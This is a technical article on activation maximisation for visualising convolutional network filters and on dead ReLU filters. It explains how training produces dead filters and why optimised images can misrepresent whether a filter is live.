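# Activation maximisation and dead filters: the limits of visualising convolutional networks

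## How activation maximisation makes a picture of a filter

Activation maximisation, which many researchers call feature visualisation, is a technique for examining what a trained neural network has learned about images. The user chooses one element of the network, and a program searches for an input image that makes this element respond as strongly as possible. Researchers read the resulting synthetic image, called the optimised image, as a picture of what the element has learned. They have applied the technique mostly to convolutional networks, which are designed for images. In these networks, the chosen element is usually a filter, a small set of learned weights that the network applies all over the image.

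Interpreting the image can go wrong in two ways. The search can produce a vivid image for a dead filter, meaning one whose output is zero for every photograph in a given collection. And if a filter responds to several unrelated things, a single image shows only one of them or a blend. The search does not make a filter dead or make it respond to several things, because it changes the image's pixels and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

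### Filters, response maps and the ReLU

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, or three grids if it is in colour. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, the filter's bias, to get the pre-activation. Finally, it applies a nonlinearity. In many convolutional networks this is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

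Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has a bias of −1 and weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On a patch that is black on the left, grey in the middle and white on the right, the weighted sum is 3, so the pre-activation is 2 and the ReLU outputs 2. On a patch of even grey, the positive and negative products cancel, so the pre-activation is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. The filter responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left.

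The network repeats the calculation at every position with the same weights, producing a grid of outputs called the filter's response map. A filter together with its map is also called a channel. The filters of the next layer take all these maps as input, just as the first layer took the image, and each later layer takes the maps of the layer before it. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) studied a network nearly identical to AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Its fifth convolutional layer has 256 filters, each with a map of 13 × 13 positions. One of these filters responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, although the network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with no class for faces.

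Printing the weights of a first-layer filter as a small image shows the edge or colour blob in it. Printing the weights of a fifth-layer filter shows very little, because they refer to the outputs of other filters. Activation maximisation is an attempt to show in pixels what such a filter responds to.

### The search

Write $x$ for the image and $a(x)$ for the response of the chosen unit, where a unit is whatever single element one visualises: a filter, one position in its map, or an output neuron. The usual objective is

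$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big(a(x) - R(x)\big),$$

where the penalty $R(x)$ grows as the image departs from what the user is willing to accept as an image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, first stated the method without a penalty. They fixed the overall size of the input instead, $\|x\| = \rho$. For a first-layer unit this version has an exact answer, since the pre-activation is a linear function of the pixels: the best input is proportional to the filter's own weights. For deeper units no such formula exists, and the program has to climb.

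*Visualizing what convnets learn* (Chollet, 2020) gives the following complete program for visualising a filter in the middle of ResNet50V2, another ImageNet classifier.

1. The program creates an image of 180 × 180 pixels in almost uniform grey, with faint random noise.
2. It runs the image through the network, reads the response map of the chosen filter and takes the average, leaving out a border two positions wide.
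3. It computes the gradient of that average with respect to every pixel, which tells how much the average would rise if the pixel value rose slightly. Training uses the same backward calculation, except that there the weights change and here they stay fixed.
4. It moves all pixels a little way along the gradient: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \partial a/\partial x$, with step size $\eta$. Chollet first rescales the gradient to length one, so that a steep or a flat spot doesn't upset the size of the step.
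5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 thirty times, then crops the result and rescales its brightness and contrast for display.

Because of that last rescaling, the contrast on the screen is not the contrast at which the filter responded.

In the edge filter example above, the search can start from even grey, 0.5 everywhere, where the pre-activation is −1. The gradient of the pre-activation at each pixel is the weight at that pixel. With a step size of 0.1, the first step darkens the left column to 0.4 and brightens the right one to 0.6, which raises the pre-activation to −0.4. After the second step it is 0.2. After the fifth, the patch is black, grey and white, and the pre-activation is 2. A sixth step would push pixels below black and above white, and the response would keep rising with every further step, so the search needs a penalty or a bound. The search in this example also has to use the pre-activation,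 because the output after the ReLU is zero at the grey start and has no gradient, so the image would never change. Erhan and colleagues defined a unit's activation as its summed input plus its bias, which is the pre-activation.

When to stop is partly a matter of taste. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation no longer rose by much, while most later programs run for a fixed number of steps, from thirty in Chollet's example to a few thousand. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps in *Feature Visualization* (2017) and found that plain gradient ascent seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. The optimised image is therefore a "maximum" only in a loose sense, since it is the point where the search ended, at best near one of possibly many local peaks.

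### What to maximise

A filter produces a map of responses, so the quantity to maximise can be defined in several ways. One option is to maximise the response at a single position, in which case only the part of the image that feeds into that position matters. Another is to maximise the average over the map, as Chollet does and as Olah and colleagues did for most of their pictures. The average rewards the pattern at every position at once, so the image may fill up with copies of it, and the number of copies is not evidence of how the pattern occurs in photographs. A third option, used for the DeepDream images, is to excite all the filters of a layer together.

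For an output class, one can maximise either the logit, which is the raw score that the network computes for the class, or the probability. The softmax function turns logits $z_j$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the probability of a class can rise while its own logit stays the same. If there are only two classes and both have logits of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises the first class's probability to 0.98, although the evidence for that class has not changed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, chose logits for this reason. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits, but they mention the possibility that the softmax is just harder to optimise through.

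Maximising a unit's raw response does not guarantee that the unit ends up as the most active one in its layer. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out that an image that maximises the output for "hartebeest" will probably excite the output for "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike. They prefer to maximise the logarithm of the softmax, which pushes the chosen unit up relative to the others. The disagreement is mainly about whether to show what drives a unit or what drives it more than its neighbours. The resulting images can differ a good deal, and viewers have to guess which kind they are seeing if the objective isn't stated.

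### Noise, and the constraints that suppress it

Maximising the activation alone tends to produce something like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output, which the network classifies as a bell pepper but a person sees as a fine-grained mess. In *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, Chollet (2016) made an image that VGG16, an older classifier, identified as a sea snake with 99.9% confidence, though it looked nothing like one. His magpie image had at most a hint of feathers.

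Engineers call such images high-frequency because their values alternate over very short distances, whereas broad shading is low-frequency. The excess of high frequencies has at least two explanations. One is that many networks shrink their maps in later layers, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. Olah and colleagues showed that each such operation creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it is passed back to the pixels. They thought this was an important part of the cause, but said they did not fully understand the cause.

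Yosinski and colleagues offered a different hypothesis, based on the size of the network's weights. They measured the average output of first-layer edge filters on ImageNet photographs and found 90 for the five filters of lowest frequency and 5.4 for the five of highest frequency, a factor of about 17. A second-layer unit that draws equally on both kinds of filter therefore needs weights about 17 times larger for the high-frequency ones. During backpropagation those weights multiply the gradient, so a change in fine stripes counts for about 17 times as much as an equal change in broad ones. The imbalance does no harm in photographs, where fine detail is weak, but the search is not limited to images with weak fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues called the explanation tentative, and it rests on averages, but it fits the images that the search produces.

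Nearly every usable version of the method therefore restricts the image somehow. The oldest restrictions suppress fine detail directly. The penalty $R(x)$ may be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the program may blur the image slightly every few steps. Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with a gradual shrinking of all pixel values towards zero and two rules that blank out unimportant pixels. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. For the output "gorilla", the four give visibly different styles of image, one with sparse outlines, another with soft low-frequency shapes. All four use the same network and unit, so a good part of what the viewer sees comes from the settings. Olah and colleagues also note that blurring removes genuine edges along with the noise.

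Another approach is to shift, turn or resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that patterns that depend on the exact alignment of pixels lose their effect and sturdier ones survive. Olah and colleagues (2017) used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, followed by a second, smaller shift. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that activation maximisation alone still often produces high-frequency artefacts, and uses the 2017 transformations to counter them.

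A third approach changes the variables of the search. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from very broad to very fine, and a Fourier parameterisation lets the program adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and separated the colours in a similar way. The new variables leave the objective and its peaks unchanged but alter the direction of steepest ascent, and therefore the peak that the search is likely to reach. Olah and colleagues were not sure whether the new variables only speed up the search or also lead it to a different result. Zhu and Cangelosi use this parameterisation with random transformations, for 1,000 steps, on three convolutional networks and one transformer. Some newer methods tie the image more closely to photographs. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical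 Features* (2025), for example, the search may shift the waves but not change their strength.

The strongest constraint is a learned image generator, a second network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $h$ into a realistic image. The program searches for the $h$ whose image $G(h)$ most excites the unit, so it can reach only images that the generator can draw. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that uses lists of 4,096 numbers and produces images with natural colours and coherent shapes. They acknowledge that a strong generator makes it unclear whether a visible feature comes from the generator or from the network under study. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) avoids generators for this reason, because a face in the result may only show that the generator is good at drawing faces. Nguyen and colleagues do have some evidence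 that the images reflect the network under study. When they trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, the generator's images also came out in swapped colours. This suggests that the colours reflect the classifier, but it is harder to say whether the same is true of shapes and objects, where a generator has much stronger biases.

### Photographs as the alternative

A simpler way to find out what activates a unit is to run the network over a large collection of natural images, meaning photographs like those it was trained on or will be used on, and keep the ones that produce the highest response. These are the unit's top dataset examples. There are often nine of them, shown whole or cropped to the relevant patch. Erhan and colleagues considered this option first, then asked why the search should be limited to existing images.

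Photographs are real inputs, and they show variety. One can look at those that produce middling responses as well as the strongest, whereas an optimised image normally shows a single extreme case. Nguyen and colleagues mention two drawbacks of photographs. The collection may lack the image that would reveal what a unit detects, and each photograph contains too much. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause may be the bird or the branch. An optimised image can help here, since nothing in the search favours adding a branch that doesn't increase the unit's response.

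The top nine photographs can also give too narrow a view of a filter. Yosinski and colleagues describe a filter whose top nine are all of dog faces. When they pointed a webcam at a room, the same filter responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Traces of flowers were visible in its optimised images, but someone who studied only the nine photographs would have missed them. One filter proves little about how often this happens, but it is a good reason to look at both photographs and optimised images. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses both, with the 20 most exciting images and a synthetic one for each learned feature.

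### From 2009 to the present

Erhan and colleagues worked with non-convolutional networks, trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They hoped to get "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". To their surprise, nine random starts for the same unit mostly led to roughly the same pattern, and the pattern for one unit seldom activated the others much. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the search no longer converged on a single pattern. They thought it "perhaps unrealistic" to expect simple pictures of units in higher layers as images grew, though they had hopes for convolutional networks.

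Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to convolutional classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Yosinski and colleagues judged the resulting class images only slightly discernible. In 2015 they introduced a stronger mix of constraints and produced a picture of every filter in all five convolutional layers of their network. They reported that one can guess an output class from a set of its optimised images in nearly every case. They were more guarded about filters, writing that "not all features correspond to natural parts".

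Olah and colleagues then produced pictures of every channel of GoogLeNet, a larger ImageNet classifier. In the abstract of *Feature Visualization*, they promise "idealized examples of what the network is trying to find", and Google Research (2017), announcing the article under the same title, claimed to show what every neuron of the network detects. The article itself is more cautious. It concludes that the technique by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and it includes examples of units that respond to odd mixtures, which led Olah and colleagues to doubt that single units are the right thing to look at.

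The method is still in use. In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) applied it to a small convolutional network that counts bacterial colonies in laboratory images. They followed the 2017 recipe, with eight images per filter and 512 steps for each. But they visualised only the first two filters in each of the four convolutional layers, and 8 filters out of 370 are too few to characterise the network.

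Bladon and Bent applied activation maximisation to a transformer-based model that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to video, treating a whole brain region as the unit. They used a Fourier parameterisation, 3,000 steps and an objective that subtracts the average response of the rest of the cortex, to discourage images that excite everything. For the region that responds most strongly to faces, the search produced eyes, noses and mouths. The best image produced a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The comparison uses only one photograph, and one of the five displayed face images is a substitute, the clearest face the method had produced.

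## What a dead filter is and how training produces one

One can run activation maximisation on any filter, including a dead one. Researchers use "dead" for several different conditions, and the number of dead filters they count depends heavily on which condition they mean.

### A definition relative to a dataset

Let $z(x,p)$ be the pre-activation of a filter at position $p$ of its response map when the input is image $x$. The filter is dead on a dataset $D$, at threshold $\varepsilon$, if

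$$\max_{x \in D}\ \max_{p}\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z(x,p)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, a dead filter outputs zero at every position for every image in $D$, so a single positive value makes it alive. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition, with the training set as $D$, but also requires the filter to remain inactive during training. In practice it allows a threshold of 0.01. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2018) uses a threshold of $10^{-12}$ and reports similar numbers of inactive filters with $10^{-4}$.

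Whether a filter is dead depends on the inputs. A filter that outputs zero for every image in ImageNet is dead on ImageNet, even if it responds to X-rays. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) makes this explicit by labelling such units "dead on $X_S$", where $X_S$ is the sample of inputs. A high proportion of dead units may indicate a problem in training or an unrepresentative sample.

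The number of dead units found can depend heavily on which images are used. Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks on small images and counted dead units separately for each class. On CIFAR-100, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in 100 classes, an average of 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead for a given class. But 4,095 of the 4,096 units were dead for some classes and alive for others, so a test on all the classes would find at most about one dead unit. The same caution applies to filters, although these networks were not convolutional.

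A filter that responds to only one image in a set of a million is not dead on that set, but about 95% of random samples of 50,000 images from it would miss that image and make the filter look dead. If a filter stays at zero for $n$ randomly drawn images, one can be 95% confident only that it responds to fewer than about $3/n$ of all images, which is 6 in 100,000 when $n$ is 50,000. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues usually check 512 training images, or 2,048 for ImageNet, and found this sufficient for deciding which filters to remove. It is weaker evidence that a filter has learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders present the same difficulty. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a count over one batch often marks rare features as dead.

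### Conditions that resemble death

A filter can output zero most of the time without being dead. *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016) introduced the average percentage of zeros, or APoZ, the share of zeros among a filter's outputs over all positions and images. On a map of 13 × 13 positions, a filter that responds to every photograph, but at only one position in each, has an APoZ of 168/169, or 99.4%, and so looks almost dead by this measure. A detector for a small object could easily behave this way.

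A filter can also respond strongly yet have no effect on the network's output if the next layer gives it weights of zero. *RandomOut* (Cohen, Lo and Ding, 2016) calls filters that contribute little to reducing the error "abandoned". Its examples include a unit stuck at zero and an active unit with a very small outgoing weight. Activation maximisation uses only the filter's response, so it may produce a good picture of a filter that barely affects the output.

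Being dead is also different from having near-zero weights. The edge filter described above has a weighted sum of at most 3. With a bias of −4 it would be dead on every possible image, even though its weights would be unchanged. With a bias of −2.5 it would respond only to edges that run almost from pure black to pure white, so it would be dead on a collection of low-contrast photographs, but a synthetic image could still activate it. A filter with weights of zero and a bias of 1 outputs 1 everywhere, so it is alive but carries no information. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) would count this filter as dead, because its definition covers any unit that maps all the data to a constant.

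In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper analysed only the weights of more than 1.4 billion "filters" from 647 publicly available networks. By a filter they mean one 3 × 3 grid of weights, which connects one input map to one output map. A filter in the usual sense, with 256 input maps, contains 256 such grids. They call a grid sparse if all nine weights are close to zero, and describe sparse grids as one form of degeneration, along with grids that nearly duplicate each other and grids that look random. On average 12% of the grids in a layer were sparse, but 56.5% of layers had less than 1%, and 9.9% had more than half. These figures do not measure how many filters were dead, because a filter with many sparse grids can respond through the remaining ones, and Gavrikov and Keuper did not run images through the networks to check whether they did.

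### How an update can kill a filter

During training, the program adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss, a number that measures the network's error. For weight $w_i$ of a filter, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{x,p} \delta(x,p)\,\mathbf{1}[z(x,p)>0]\;v_i(x,p),$$

where $v_i$ is the input value that falls on the weight and $\delta$ tells how much the loss would rise if the filter's output rose slightly. The middle factor is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones. The gradient for the bias is the same sum without $v_i$.

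Suppose the edge filter has its original bias of −1 and the training batch contains only the black, grey and white patch, which gives a pre-activation of 2. Suppose also that $\delta = 1$, so a lower output would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update lowers the bias to −1.1, the three right-hand weights to 0.9 and the three middle ones to −0.05. The left-hand weights stay the same because the pixels under them are black. The pre-activation falls to 1.525, which is still positive, so the filter can go on learning.

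With a learning rate of 1, the same update lowers the bias to −2, the right-hand weights to 0 and the middle ones to −0.5. The pre-activation on the patch is now −2.75. Because the filter has no positive weights left, no image with pixel values from 0 to 1 can bring its pre-activation above −2, so one step has made it dead on every dataset of such images. From then on, the middle factor in the gradient is zero for every image and position, so the loss no longer affects the filter's weights or bias. The filter also passes no gradient back to earlier layers.

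A filter can also die gradually. If lower output reduces the loss on most images, many small updates decrease the bias until only a few patches still activate the filter. One more update may then stop those patches from activating it too.

Courses on convolutional networks commonly warn that all-zero response maps for many different inputs can indicate dead filters and a learning rate that is too high. An all-zero map for a single image is weak evidence of a dead filter, because a selective filter outputs zero for most images. Google's *best practices* for training networks also recommend a lower learning rate to keep ReLU units from dying.

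Dufort-Labbé and colleagues compare the process to a random walk with a trap. In their simplest model, a quantity $w$ starts at $w_0 > 0$, moves at random and stops for good when it reaches zero. The probability that it is still moving after time $t$, with learning rate $\eta$, is

$$P(\text{alive at } t) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_0}{\sqrt{2\eta t}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. For $w_0 = 1$ and $\eta t = 1$ this is 68%; if the learning rate is four times as high, it is 38%. The model leaves out any pull from the loss towards useful weights, and it predicts that every unit will die eventually. In the real networks the count rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues attribute this to the gradients, which shrink for all units once the network fits its training data.

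They also tested the trap in a small fully connected network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Updates using only the random part of the gradient killed about as many units as normal training did. Adding random noise to the weights of all units, including dead ones, killed far fewer, because the noise could also reactivate dead units. This is fairly direct evidence that the asymmetry matters, at least in a small network.

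Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, identifies two further influences, one of which is the number of inputs to a unit. The optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, changes a weight by at most about the learning rate in one step. If the changes all push the unit's pre-activation the same way, their effects add up. A 3 × 3 filter with 512 input maps has 4,608 weights, so with inputs of around 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step could shift its pre-activation by about 4.6.

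The other influence is how far a unit's inputs lie from zero compared with how much they vary. When the inputs are all similar, a unit tends to be either on or off for all of them. Norton trained agents to play the video game Pong, whose screen is mostly a constant bright background. In the first trained layer, 3 to 6 of the 64 units stayed alive, and subtracting the average screen raised this to between 59 and 63. That layer was fully connected and the convolutional layers before it were random and frozen, so the effect may differ in size in an ordinary classifier. The evidence on the number of inputs is weaker, as Norton acknowledges.

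### When a dead filter can revive

A dead filter gets no gradient from the loss, but its inputs may change. The other filters in its layer still send gradients to earlier layers, and the resulting updates can by chance make the dead filter's pre-activation positive for some image. It then starts to learn again. A first-layer filter cannot recover this way because its inputs are pixels, which change only if the training images do.

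Whether dead filters revive seems to depend heavily on the optimiser. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard classifier with 3,904 convolutional filters, on CIFAR-10, which has images like those in CIFAR-100 but only ten classes. With Adam, over 99% of the filters that died never revived. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, which does not adapt the step size to each weight, about 75% of the filters that died were still dead at the end. Revivals happened mostly when the learning rate dropped, and most of the revived filters soon died again. Removing dead filters during training hardly affected the final accuracy, so the ones that might have revived were apparently not important.

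Cohen and colleagues revive filters deliberately with a method called RandomOut. It sums the absolute gradients of the loss with respect to a filter's weights, and gives the filter new random weights if the sum falls below a threshold such as $10^{-8}$. They tested it on a version of the classifier Inception-V3 without batch normalisation, which failed to learn CIFAR-10 from 26% of random starting points. RandomOut enabled the network to learn from all of those starting points and raised the median accuracy by 3.3%. However, a tiny gradient does not prove that a filter is dead, because it can also mean that the network has finished learning, or that the filter is useful but cannot correct the remaining errors.

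### Batch normalisation, weight decay and leaky activations

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales a filter's weighted sums so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 over each training batch. It then multiplies the result $\hat{x}$ by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. For positive $\gamma$, the ReLU passes a value only where

$$\hat{x} > -\beta/\gamma.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the filter responds wherever its weighted sum is above average, so a large update to the convolutional weights cannot kill it in the way described above. Changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ still can. If $\beta = -1$ and $\gamma$ shrinks to 0.1, the weighted sum has to be more than ten standard deviations above average to produce any output.

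Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, can produce dead filters. Mehta and colleagues propose that a selective filter, one that responds to few images, gets a gradient from the loss only occasionally, while its weights shrink at every step. On their account, if the loss does not restore the weights' scale often enough, the filter dies. A related technique, L2 regularisation, adds the shrinking term to the gradient before the optimiser computes the step. Adam enlarges steps for weights whose gradients have been small, so it also enlarges the shrinking of rarely active filters. In a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Adam with L2 regularisation left 71% of the convolutional filters inactive at a test error of 10.5%. SGD reached the same error with no inactive filters, but with much stronger regularisation it left 54% inactive at a test error of 30.9%.

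Weight decay can also occasionally revive a filter if it shrinks only the weights and the bias is positive. As the weights shrink, the bias eventually exceeds their negative contribution and the filter responds again. If the bias is negative, the filter stays dead. Decay that shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor can't revive a filter, because the pre-activation moves towards zero but stays negative.

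Leaky ReLU makes it easier for filters to recover because it multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.05, the edge filter at −2.75 would output about −0.14, and its weights would still receive one-twentieth of the usual gradient. Under the strict definition, a filter with this activation is dead only if its pre-activation is exactly zero, so a different criterion is needed. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a different criterion for each family of activation functions, and for Leaky ReLU it is a low output compared with the rest of the batch. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call a filter "almost dead" if its output is negative for every image in a large batch. These differing criteria make counts of dead filters harder to compare.

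*The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) keeps the ordinary ReLU for computing outputs but uses the slope of a smooth function to compute gradients. In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a "sizable group" of units in layers 12 and 13 never responded after normal training. With the substitute gradient, most units in those layers responded moderately often.

### How common dead filters are

The best-known early figures come from Hu and colleagues, who ran VGG-16 on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They found 631 units with an APoZ above 90%, including some in the fully connected layers. The average APoZ rose from 31% in the second convolutional layer to 93% in the last. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) studied variants of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and also found that units closer to the output tend to be active less often.

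The 631 units were not all dead, and possibly very few were. In one round of trimming, Hu and colleagues removed 24 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer and 619 units in the next layer, choosing those with an APoZ well above their layer's average. The share of images with the right label among the network's top five guesses fell from 88.4% to 85.9%. Removing units that were dead on those images could not have changed any answer, so some of the removed units were active. After further training the share rose to 90.3%, so the network could do without them.

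Stricter counts range from none to most of a network:

| Source | Units and training | Images | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Convolutional filters, seven-layer network, Adam with L2 | CIFAR-10 training set | No response above $10^{-12}$ | 71% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Same network and method | CIFAR-100 training set | Same | 47% |
| Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto | Last hidden layer, fully connected networks, SGD | One class at a time, four datasets | No response | 24–56% |
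| *The Resurrection of the ReLU* | VGG-16, layers 12 and 13 | CIFAR-100 | No response in a training epoch | "Sizable group", no percentage |

At the low end, *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) reports no dead units in three tiny digit classifiers with 12 to 24 hidden units. Spare capacity probably explains part of the difference. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), a small convolutional network with 12 channels, trained with Adam and weight decay, learned to imitate one with 4, and the spare channels died.

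Task difficulty seems to matter for the same reason. When Mehta and colleagues trained their network on ImageNet with Adam and L2 regularisation, the inactive filters disappeared. Gavrikov and Keuper likewise found fewer near-zero grids in ImageNet classifiers than in oversized networks trained on CIFAR-10. The high percentages from small datasets are therefore a poor guide to the networks that researchers most often visualise. Counts from 2025 or 2026 for a standard ImageNet classifier, with a stated threshold, are hard to find, so anyone who wants to interpret a filter has to check whether it activates on images from the intended use.

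## Blank pictures of live filters and vivid pictures of dead ones

Activation maximisation can produce a blank picture for a live filter and a vivid picture for a dead one, so an optimised image cannot replace checking the filter's responses to a dataset. Whether the search finds a picture depends on the starting image, the quantity it maximises and the gradient at each step. A filter is classed as live or dead only by its responses to the images in the dataset, which the search normally doesn't use.

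### An example with two pixels

Suppose that images have just two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with values from 0 to 1, and that these are equal in every natural image. Natural images then have the form $(t,t)$. This exaggerates the tendency of neighbouring pixels in real photographs to be similar.

Filter A has weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.2, so its pre-activation is $x_1 - x_2 - 0.2$. This equals −0.2 on every natural image, so the filter is dead. But the image (1, 0) gives a pre-activation of 0.8.

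Filter B has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5. On a natural image its pre-activation is $2t - 1.5$, which is positive when $t$ is above 0.75. The filter is alive on any dataset that contains an image that bright.

Suppose the search starts from even grey, (0.5, 0.5). The pre-activation is −0.2 for filter A and −0.5 for filter B, so both filters output zero. If the program maximises the output after the ReLU, the gradient for each pixel is

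$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{ReLU}(z)}{\partial x_i} = \mathbf{1}[z>0]\; w_i ,$$

which is zero for both filters. The image never changes. This is a stalled optimisation, and it returns the same grey image for the dead filter as for the live one.

If the program maximises the pre-activation instead, the gradient equals the weights, so the search moves at once. With a step size of 0.1, five steps take filter A to (1, 0), where it responds with 0.8, and filter B to (1, 1), where it responds with 0.5. Filter A, the dead one, has the stronger response and the picture with more contrast.

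Random starts do not solve the problem. If each pixel starts at a random value between 0 and 1, a search on the output after the ReLU can move only if the pre-activation is positive at the start. This is true of 32% of starts with filter A, the dead filter, and 12.5% with filter B, the live one, so the search can move more than twice as often with the dead filter.

| Filter on natural images | Search | What the result means | Example |
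|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to some | Finds a picture | The picture shows one input that suits a live filter; the photographs that activate it may look different | B, maximising the pre-activation |
| Responds to some | Stalls | The starting image gave no gradient; another start or objective may work | B, maximising the output after the ReLU from grey |
| Responds to none | Finds a picture | The picture shows a pattern that raises the pre-activation, but no image in the dataset raises it above zero | A, maximising the pre-activation |
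| Responds to none | Stalls | The blank is what one would expect of a dead filter, but live filters produce it too | A, maximising the output after the ReLU from grey |

In all four cases the filter is the same after the search as before it.

### Programs that skip stalled filters

Keras, a widely used neural network library, used to include an example script called *Visualization of the filters of VGG16, via gradient ascent in input space*. The script visualises the 512 filters of a late convolutional layer. For each filter, it starts from a grey image about 80 pixels wide with faint noise, maximises the filter's average output after the ReLU, and enlarges the image nine times along the way. At the initial size, the filter's map has no more than 25 positions. If the filter outputs zero at all of them, there is no gradient, and the script moves on to the next filter, with the code comment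 "some filters get stuck to 0, we can skip them".

The script then sorts the remaining images by their final response and arranges as many of the highest as will fill a square grid, on the stated assumption that these look better. The largest square that 512 images can fill is 22 × 22, or 484, so at least 28 filters are missing even if none stalls. Because the grid has no gaps, a viewer can't tell how many filters the script skipped.

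This is a sensible way to make an attractive figure, but the grid doesn't represent the whole layer. It may omit live filters like filter B and include dead ones like filter A. Sorting by response doesn't help, since filter A would rank above filter B.

Chollet's 2020 example has no such check and saves a picture for each of the first 64 filters in one layer. It rarely needs the check because that layer of ResNet50V2 ends in an addition with no ReLU after it, so a negative value does not block the gradient. The example presents each picture as the pattern the filter responds to, without testing whether any photograph activates the filter.

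If a run of this program stalled, the final contrast rescaling would make the faint noise in the starting image about four times as strong, so the result would not look blank. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the filter responds to fine texture.

### Starting from photographs

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Visualization Methods for Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Jacquemod (2017) measured how often activation maximisation fails when it starts from random noise. Jacquemod picked 50 filters at random from VGG16's last convolutional layer and maximised the average of each filter's map. On average, only 11 of the 50 got past the first step, and the others appear in the thesis as black squares. The same procedure worked well for early layers. Jacquemod's explanation is that deeper filters are more specific, so random noise is unlikely to contain anything that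 activates them.

Starting from a photograph of a dog activated more filters, but the dog remained visible in the resulting images. Jacquemod therefore settled on the following procedure.

1. The program picks four images at random from the validation set, crops them to the area that one position in the filter's map depends on, and averages them.
2. It runs the search from this average.
3. If there is no gradient, it tries again with four other images, up to 100 times.
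4. If the search succeeds, it subtracts the starting image from the result and runs the search again from what is left, to reduce the influence of the start.

With this procedure, nearly all the VGG16 filters produced a picture. The starting image had therefore caused most of the black squares, so they would have been a very poor guide to which filters were dead.

The procedure was less successful on a network that locates small objects, such as stents, in X-ray images of the heart. About half of the 32 filters in its last convolutional layer still produced nothing. Jacquemod suggests in the main text that such a failure can be evidence that a filter is dead, but warns in an appendix that the filter may have learned something complex that most images lack. The warning seems right, because even if one starting image in a hundred activates a filter, 100 random attempts have a 37% chance of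 all missing.

Averaging can also make a live filter harder to activate. Suppose the brightness $t$ of the natural images in the two-pixel example is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single natural image then activates filter B 25% of the time, but an average of four does so only about 4% of the time, because dark images usually offset bright ones. At least one of a hundred attempts would almost certainly still succeed, but the picture of a filter that needs something rarer could easily stay blank.

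Success doesn't prove that a filter is alive either. In the two-pixel example, an average of natural images is itself a natural image, so filter A would fail every time, as it should. An average of four photographs is not a photograph. It looks like a multiple exposure, and a filter in a deep layer may respond to an accidental combination of shapes in it although it responds to none of the four photographs alone. (For a first-layer filter this can't happen, because the pre-activation for the average is the average of the four pre-activations.)

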